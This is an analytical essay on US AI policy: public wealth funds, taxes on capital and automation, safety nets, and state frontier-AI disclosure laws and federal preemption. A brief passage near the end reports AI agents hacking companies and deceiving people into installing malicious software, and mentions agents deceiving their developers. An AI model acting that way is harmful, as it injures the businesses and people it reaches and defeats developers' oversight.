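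Suppose the fund holds $1 trillion, earns 5 percent a year above inflation and pays all of that to the country's roughly 340 million residents. The yearly payout is $50 billion, or about $147 each, and the fund keeps its value. The $1 trillion costs about $2,900 per resident, so the payments take twenty years to match the cost. Congress could build the fund over ten years by contributing $79.5 billion a year, roughly a sixth of corporate income tax revenue, and letting the returns accumulate. It could also borrow the money. At an interest rate of 2 percent above inflation, interest would take $20 billion of the yearly return, leaving about $88 per person. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the shares fell.

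The same assumptions give these results for funds of other sizes:

| Fund | Size | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI, at a valuation of $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $6 |
| The example above | $1 trillion | $147 |
| Enough to pay $1,000 a year | $6.8 trillion | $1,000 |
| Enough to pay $1,000 a month | $81.6 trillion | $12,000 |

The usual American model for a public wealth fund is Alaska's Permanent Fund. It holds $91 billion and will pay eligible residents $1,200 each in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But Alaska has only about 740,000 people, so the fund holds roughly $123,000 per person. A national fund with as much per person would need about $42 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

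Alaska paid for its fund with oil money. The state constitution reserves a quarter of mineral royalties for the fund, and Norway taxes oil profits at about 78 percent, as the critical essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out. OpenAI named no comparable source of money.

### Taxing capital instead of wages

OpenAI's argument for new taxes is that AI will increase profits and capital gains while reducing the wages that fund Social Security and health programs. For example, an unmarried worker who earns $80,000 pays about $8,800 in federal income tax, and the worker and employer together pay about $12,200 in payroll taxes. If the employer replaces the worker with an AI service costing $30,000 a year, its profit rises by about $56,000, on which it owes about $11,800 at the 21 percent corporate rate. The government loses roughly $9,200 a year, assuming that the worker finds no other job and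 the AI supplier makes no taxable profit. Social Security loses more than that figure suggests, because it depends on payroll taxes and gets nothing from the corporate tax.

OpenAI, as quoted by CFO Dive, lists four options: higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", corporate income, "sustained AI-driven returns" and automated labor. It also suggests rewarding firms that retain and retrain workers, much as governments already reward research spending (PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*).

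Economists are most skeptical of the tax on automated labor, often called a robot tax, which Bill Gates suggested almost a decade ago. Gates wanted it both to slow automation and to pay for retraining. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains that it cannot do much of both, because a tax high enough to discourage companies from using AI leaves little AI use to tax. The Tax Foundation, which favors broad taxes with few special rules, argued in Fortune (2026) that taxes on computing power or on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, would penalize firms for adopting new technology.

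A tax on unusually high profits has better support in economic theory, because a company that earns far more than it needed to justify an investment would have made the investment even with the tax. So far, however, the value of AI companies lies mostly in their share prices rather than in profits. Shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and if they hold their shares until death, their heirs never owe tax on the gain up to that point. The Tax Policy Center's options include ending that exemption, which would not require defining AI.

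### Safety nets with a trigger

OpenAI's eighth idea is for the government to choose measures of job disruption and set a threshold for each. When a measure crosses its threshold, extra cash, training and wage insurance would start without a new vote in Congress. Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paying job.

The United States already has a weak version of this. Under a 1970 law, unemployed workers in a state can receive up to 13 more weeks of benefits when the state's unemployment rate among insured workers is at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent above its average for the same period in the previous two years. Florida goes further by tying the length of its ordinary benefits to the unemployment rate. It pays for 12 weeks when the rate is 5 percent or lower and adds a week for each half point above that, up to 23 weeks.

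These triggers respond to unemployment from any cause. A trigger specific to AI would need a way to tell whether AI caused a layoff, and employers have reasons to overstate or understate its role. Some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that explanation appeals to investors. A simpler design would ignore causes and respond to job losses in a particular occupation. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, is designing "livelihood insurance" along these lines with a grant from OpenAI.

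### A shorter week

OpenAI suggests that employers and unions run trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. If output holds up, workers would keep the hours saved as a permanently shorter week or as paid leave. To match the output of a 40-hour week, they would have to produce 25 percent more per hour. AI might make that possible in an office that writes reports, but a nursing home that needs someone present all night would have to hire more staff.

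In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies cut hours without cutting pay, and 56 of them chose to continue when the trial ended. They had all volunteered, and a firm that expected to lose output would probably not have signed up.

A shorter workweek was once closer to becoming law than it is now. In April 1933, when a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a 30-hour week, but the Roosevelt administration opposed the bill and the House never passed it. Sanders's 2024 bill for a 32-hour week never received a floor vote.

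### The reception

Some early readers welcomed the list. Vincent, who researches the value of people's data, found the range of ideas "quite exciting", and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* praised the fund for directly addressing inequality. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treated the list as marketing and pointed to concepts in it that OpenAI had helped defeat in California.

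Sanders met Altman and concluded that the public needed more than a share of the money. Unions could make a similar complaint. OpenAI wants workers to have a "voice" but never mentions collective bargaining, the usual way for workers to get one, and according to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, the word "union" appears only once in OpenAI's document. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had made collective bargaining a central demand of its own AI program in October 2025. According to Brookings, however, just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

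*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* makes two further charges. The first is that every proposal matches legislation that had already failed or never got beyond a concept. It cites the 32-hour week, a wealth tax that never received a committee vote, and a bill to strengthen unions that passed the House and died in the Senate. The charge is about half right. Democrats, including Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet, proposed stronger triggers for unemployment benefits in 2021, and Congress did not adopt them. But a robot tax "has no bill number", according to the essay, so Congress never rejected one. A wealth fund was an active presidential initiative, and Congress was working on grid expansion. Many major American reforms also failed several times before they passed, so an earlier defeat does not show that a proposal will always lack votes.

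The essay's second charge, that OpenAI committed to nothing, was accurate in April. OpenAI offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 each, up to $1 million in credits for its own products, and a place in Washington to hold discussions. In August, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) announced 14 grants worth $1 million in total, plus the credits. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 21 minutes, based on the essay's figure of $25 billion in annual revenue. But the recipients include likely critics, such as the Tax Foundation and the conservative American Enterprise Institute, which is running a commission with the center-left Urban Institute. The recipients will report results in 2027.

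Altman may have made a larger offer in private. The Financial Times reported in July that he was floating a plan for each leading AI company to give the government a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's share would be worth about $42.5 billion at the valuation in the table above, a real sacrifice for its shareholders. But if the offer depends on rivals doing the same, OpenAI gives up nothing while they refuse.

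### Trump's order and what replaced it

On February 3, 2025, fourteen months before OpenAI's list appeared, Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to deliver a plan for a national wealth fund within 90 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to set up the fund within a year. Its stated aims included sounder public finances, lower taxes and more American influence abroad, whereas OpenAI's fund would pay citizens directly. Neither proposal settled where the money would come from, though the White House noted that the federal government already owned assets worth $5.7 trillion.

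By July 2026 the administration had made little progress on the fund, Fortune reported. Officials instead bought stakes in individual companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 such deals across several agencies. In the best-known deal, the government bought 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid mostly by converting grants that Congress had approved under Biden, so the deal needed no new vote.

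In June 2026 Trump extended the approach to AI, saying that under some of the ideas he had heard "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Chen's *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (2026) reported that senior officials were exploring payments to households from stakes in leading AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that these stakes would be voluntary. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in the companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, Trump had discussed stakes with the industry, but nobody had published details as of July.

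Critics suspect that public stakes would be a good deal for the companies. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making money. A government that owned shares in these companies could lose money by imposing strict safety rules. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues from the left that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

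### Sanders's fund

Sanders's bill would make the stakes compulsory through a one-time tax on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, payable in shares equal to half of the company. Firms such as Google that also have other businesses would first have to separate their AI operations. The fund could not sell the shares, and it would pay out 5 percent of their value each year, partly in cash and partly for housing, education and health care. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects about $1,000 per person at first. That implies a fund of at least $6.8 trillion and AI businesses worth at least $13.6 trillion.

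The cash would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many of the companies make no profit. If they paid no dividends, the fund would have nothing to distribute, even if its shares were worth trillions of dollars.

The bill would also give the government seats on company boards and votes to match its shares, because Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. These powers place the bill on the scale of public control over frontier AI, unlike a fund that only collected dividends. A shareholder with half the votes could block many company decisions without any new safety law. The president would appoint the seven people who cast the government's votes, subject to Senate confirmation, so if Democrats passed the bill soon, Trump would make the first appointments.

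*An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that government directors would create perverse incentives and that the tax would probably reach well beyond the leading firms. Companies or shareholders could also challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), a summary of the Congressional Research Service report. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill expires in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

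### What other officeholders proposed

| Kind of plan | Example | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff reporting | New York asks employers planning mass layoffs whether automation is a cause | In force since March 2025 |
| Layoff reporting | Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would make large companies report AI-related job cuts to the Labor Department | Senate bill, introduced November 2025 |
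| Retraining | Students may use federal Pell Grants for job training courses as short as eight weeks | In force since July 2026 |
| Retraining | Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, would have AI companies pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure | Policy paper, September 2025 |
| Automation tax | Sanders called for a robot tax in a Senate staff report | Report, October 2025 |
| Cash or capital | The government puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law signed July 2025 |

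The two federal measures that became law, the Pell change and the children's accounts, were part of the Republican tax and spending act of 2025 and do not mention AI. Brookings found in June 2026 that states were acting without a national policy, with measures such as a "right to retraining" and rules that keep a human involved in automated work. Layoff reporting has the broadest appeal in Congress because it costs little and does not commit anyone to a remedy. But it may produce poor data. In the first months of New York's rule, hundreds of employers filed layoff notices and almost none cited automation.

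Politicians of both parties like retraining, but its results are often disappointing. Congress let the main federal program for workers displaced by trade stop taking new applicants in 2022, after decades of argument over whether it worked.

### Leicht's argument

In June 2025 Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *AI & Jobs* that worry about AI and jobs had gained political momentum but that there was no workable policy to address it. Barack Obama and Steve Bannon had both predicted that job losses would become a major issue. Leicht expected both parties to see an advantage in it. Democrats could attack Republicans for siding with Silicon Valley, and Republicans could present themselves as defenders of work. He judged proposals by whether a mainstream policymaker would feel good about introducing them as a bill the next day.

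Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, failed that test. It would replace workers' pay but not the sense of purpose they get from a job or the bargaining power they have because employers need them. A government could stop paying once citizens had lost that power. Most Americans opposed the idea in 2020, and Leicht expected support to fall further once opponents told voters they would have to pay for it. Altman had since promoted giving people a share of computing power instead, but few voters know what they would do with it. Leicht thought requirements for human approval would look like red tape. Leicht also thought neither party would want to block companies from adopting AI, since Republicans had allies in the technology industry and Democrats feared looking hostile to progress.

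Other evidence supports part of Leicht's case against basic income. Altman helped fund a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less per week than a comparison group, according to results published in 2024. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have barred their cities and counties from running guaranteed income programs. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that permanent income support would probably be necessary if AI reduced demand for labor on a large scale.

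Brookings in effect answered Leicht a year later under the heading "From no policy ideas to many". It sorts proposals into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence employers and workers, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter week or shared ownership. Brookings argues that looking for one complete solution is a mistake, and Leicht had also recommended combining several measures. Brookings adds that funded apprenticeships already have champions in both parties. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing workable exists, though the popular measures are modest compared with the losses Leicht had in mind. By 2026 Leicht was discussing better labor data and subsidies for hiring junior workers with ChinaTalk, and either could be a bill that a mainstream politician would introduce.

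Another reply is that politicians don't need a policy yet. In an interview with Platformer, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards argues against expecting mass job losses. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption from AI as of July 2026. Congress could reasonably wait for that evidence before passing a tax, which it can do when it needs the money, but waiting makes less sense for an automatic safety net, which is useful only if Congress sets it up beforehand.

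### Radical, premature or unfunded

Opponents' objections vary by plan. They see basic income and Sanders's 50 percent tax as radical. They say automation taxes would harm growth, and many would still say so if job losses had already begun. Few people object in principle to a safety net that expands in a crisis, so the obstacles there are a lack of evidence of a crisis and a lack of money. Trump's support for the wealth fund has made it hard for Republicans to call public ownership of companies socialist, so the fund's main problem is also money.

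| Sign | Public wealth fund | New taxes | Automatic safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | Trump for voluntary stakes, Sanders for compulsory ones | Many Democrats for taxes on capital, Sanders for a robot tax | Some Democrats, with interest from think tanks in both camps |
| How far it has got | An order without a fund, about 30 company stakes and a Senate bill | Proposals only | A weak version in law since 1970, nothing specific to AI |
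| What AI companies say | OpenAI proposed a fund, and Altman reportedly floated 5 percent stakes | OpenAI and Amodei accept higher taxes in principle | OpenAI proposed it without a threshold or a budget |
| What polls show | About three quarters of adults fear AI job losses, which is not the same as wanting a fund | About six in ten favored higher taxes on large corporations in 2025 | The same fear of job losses, but a majority against basic income in 2020 |
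| How opponents answer it | Conflicts of interest and the constitution | Damage to growth and the difficulty of defining automation | Too early, and nobody has said who pays |

In December 2026, a public wealth fund built from voluntary stakes was inside the Overton window for both parties, although Republicans' acceptance depended heavily on Trump. A compulsory 50 percent stake was outside the window for Republicans and untested among Democrats, few of whom had taken a public position. Supporting higher taxes on corporations and capital gains was politically safe for most Democrats and dangerous for Republicans, as it had been long before AI. A robot tax was outside the window for both parties.

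The safety net is harder to place in the Overton window because no politician has had to vote on a version designed for AI. Opinion on it could change quickly in a recession. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits.

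## Disclosure laws in the states and attempts to override them

Laws that require AI companies to disclose their safety plans and serious incidents are much less demanding than Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' shares, and they have got much further. No American state had such a law for frontier AI at the start of 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all did by July 2026. A client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), called the result "essentially a national framework". The California and New York laws are weaker versions of bills that the states' governors would not accept.

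While the states legislated, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried to stop them through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

### The California bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, a threshold that no known model met at the time.

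Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer's central duty was to take reasonable care, a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. The developer had to write a safety plan before training began and test the finished model. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The developer judged this risk itself, without needing an official's approval, but the attorney general could sue if it judged badly. SB 1047 therefore gave the public more control than audits would, but less than pre-release approval would.

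The bill split both the industry and the Democratic Party. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Meta vice president told lawmakers that it would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist". Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Anthropic, which had won some amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

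In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is reasonable, but it does not explain why the bill he signed exactly one year later used the same computing threshold and applied most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new bill covered fewer companies than SB 1047 and required far less of them.

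### The California bill that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended an approach based on transparency. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, put much of that advice into law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training, with a duty of reasonable care | Published, and the company must follow it |
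| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to switch the model off completely | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud computing firms | Must check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No requirement |
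| New regulator | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The penalties show how much the demands on developers had shrunk. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to $300 million for a later one.

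The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets each large AI developer write its own safety rules and then holds the developer to them. The developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft, and must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, but has no power to object that the framework is too weak.

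The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A company must report the theft of a frontier model only if the theft results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required companies to report any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

Some of the cuts came in the last weeks. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for Assembly members, lists thirteen recent amendments to the bill. They removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

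Anthropic endorsed the bill and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It pointed out that the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already followed. This made the bill easy to support, but it also means the law changed the companies' behavior less than its sponsors might have hoped. The law's main effect is to make it harder for a company to drop these practices when competition increases.

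The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. These groups expected some law to pass and objected to the bill's thresholds and deadlines. The Senate passed an early version, which dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, by 37 to 0 with Republican votes. It passed the much-changed final bill by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

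### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar course to California, but with a single bill. In June 2025 the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. The bill would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

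The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee AI companies, but lost the ban on unsafe releases. They also lost a threshold based on the cost of training, which would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Two Democratic governors had now rejected a ban on unsafe releases after their legislatures had passed it, which suggests that such a ban was politically safer for a legislator to support than for a governor to sign.

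The new office may matter more than the deadline, because it lets New York tighten its rules without another vote in the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the office can require additional reports and publications by regulation.

Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an independent body. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Anintent, which cites NBC News. Legislators had changed the text to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, and had specified that private citizens could not sue under it, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6, 2026. Senate Republicans described the law's duties without criticizing them in their announcement,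 *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
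| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws use the same thresholds for computing and revenue. They also define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Companies that already comply in California and New York should therefore need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This similarity, and the fact that only three states had frontier safety laws, weakens the usual argument for preemption, which is that companies cannot cope with fifty conflicting sets of rules.

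### The 99 to 1 vote

The main attempt to stop the states came before any of these laws existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a provision that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to make compliance a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it.

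On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, voted to keep it.

The vote count overstates how strongly senators felt. Cruz also voted for removal, because the moratorium was clearly going to lose and a senator who stood by it would have gained nothing and given a future opponent material for an attack ad. But the electoral definition of the Overton window is about that calculation. No senator who might face voters again thought the moratorium was worth a recorded vote. A ban on state rules with nothing to replace them was outside the window for both parties.

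The vote is much weaker evidence of senators' views on disclosure. SB 53 had not yet passed, and the Republicans who led the resistance were concerned with other laws. Blackburn wanted federal standards to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives", according to Fox News, and Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to ban chatbots for minors. Blackburn's state had already passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. A narrower bill that spared such laws might have kept several of these senators on Cruz's side while still overriding a law like SB 53.

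It is also uncontroversial for one level of government to override another. SB 53 itself prevents California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This drew little opposition, probably because the law put state rules in place of local ones.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to block state AI laws by November 2025. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, acknowledged that the idea was controversial, and the House leaders gave up in early December.

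Both times, the sponsors tried to pass preemption as part of a large bill that members had other reasons to support. This suggests that the sponsors doubted they could win a separate vote on it.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law, so the states' laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress decided otherwise. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has made this argument against every federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

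Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The administration had more influence over Republicans. In February 2026 the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed a disclosure bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, and the bill failed. A Republican who supports disclosure may have less to fear from voters than from the president, although a legislator who angers the president can also lose the next primary.

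### Preemption with federal rules attached

In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer federal requirements for AI companies in return. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and require audits of the leading companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

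The draft cut the period from ten years in the 2025 moratorium to three and added federal duties that no state had yet put into effect. Preemption was also part of later Senate talks and of a bill that Anthropic drafted. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democratic victories in November will not end the patchwork of state laws but could produce a federal standard.

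### OpenAI's blueprint

Two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes "reverse federalism", in which states develop and refine a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. The rules would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for a yearly independent audit. Congress would then override state laws that address the same frontier risks, but states could still regulate matters such as children's safety and electricity.

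OpenAI also wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

OpenAI had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, so endorsing three state laws and mandatory audits was a considerable change. The state laws had changed the politics of preemption. In 2025 a company could ask Congress to override state rules without offering anything in return, but by mid-2026 OpenAI was offering to accept those same rules nationally.

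Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the blueprint describes preemption in far more detail than the institutions the rest of it depends on. Congress can override state laws with one sentence, but the evaluations and audits need agreed ways to measure dangerous capabilities, a supply of qualified auditors and a much larger CAISI, none of which exists yet. If preemption takes effect first, companies could spend years under neither state nor federal rules. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks as an example of such delays. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

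OpenAI partly addresses this by writing that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place". But Congress might consider a framework in place on the day it passes the law, long before CAISI can test anything. The danger is smaller for disclosure, which Khan considers the part readiest to use, since Congress could copy SB 53's requirements and apply them at once.

Congress could also delay preemption until the federal system is working. California's SB 53 has a version of this for incident reports. The state can designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own rule, and companies can then comply with California's rule by following the federal standard. If the federal standard weakens, California must withdraw the designation.

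### The sponsors ask for more

On September 3, 2026, five legislators who had led the work on the three state laws said the situation called for something much stronger. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of AI agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It calls on the leading AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which would slow the development of more capable systems until safety work catches up. Outside bodies would check that each company complies. The legislators describe coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

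The incidents they cite show a gap in their own laws. Under SB 53, a company whose AI agent hacks another business does not have to report the hack unless someone is hurt, the damage reaches the catastrophic threshold, or the agent deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

The legislators say that the agreement would not replace government action, and that they are turning to the companies because AI is advancing faster than governments can respond. Asking companies for restraint is also politically easier than asking colleagues to vote for it. None of the five had managed to enact even a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. But any company that refuses to join a voluntary agreement gains an advantage, and competitors that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law.

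### Leicht's verdict on the first opening

In December 2024, shortly after the veto of SB 1047, Anton Leicht assessed what safety advocates had achieved in the two years since ChatGPT's release in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024). Leicht concluded that "the policy window was too small for the ambitions thrown at it", referring to Kingdon's policy window rather than the Overton window. Leicht argued that advocates had tried to regulate dangers that did not exist yet, so the costs were immediate and nobody could see the benefits, and that they had united their opponents, who would be better organized next time. Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on building government bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

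Much of this has held up. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, but the institute survived under its new name and is now central to OpenAI's plan. Opponents did organize, and industry-funded groups later spent money against sponsors of state laws. No state has enacted SB 1047's central duty.

Leicht was too pessimistic about what the failed bill had contributed. He doubted that the campaigns of 2023 and 2024 had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely. SB 53 is not comprehensive, but it became law within ten months of his essay, and the veto led directly to it through the expert group that Newsom appointed. Wiener also knew by then which clauses the industry would fight. We can't tell from California's record whether an advocate who started with disclosure in 2024 would have won a disclosure law a year earlier, or would have met the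 same opposition and ended up with less.

### The European Union

Europe already had binding rules on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish or file information about them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The computing threshold for these extra duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. Leicht noted in 2024 that the act was very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The duties for general-purpose models remained. Even in Europe, where politicians had accepted far more regulation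 than any American state, rules on frontier developers proved easier to keep than rules affecting thousands of ordinary businesses.

### The five signs applied

| Sign | State disclosure laws | Preemption with nothing in return | Preemption with federal safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | Three Democratic governors, and legislators of both parties in Illinois | Trump, Cruz and House Republican leaders in 2025 | Obernolte and Trahan |
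| How far it has got | Law in three states, in force in one | Passed the House inside a larger bill, then lost 99 to 1 in the Senate | A discussion draft |
| What AI companies say | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI wants similar rules nationally | Large technology companies lobbied for it, and Anthropic's chief executive opposed it | OpenAI proposed a version |
| What polls show | In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development | Voters opposed it by about three to one in a 2025 poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a critic of the idea | Little that separates it from preemption in general |
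| How opponents answer it | They argue about thresholds, deadlines and duplication | They defend states' rights and laws that protect children | They argue about its length, its scope and what replaces state law |

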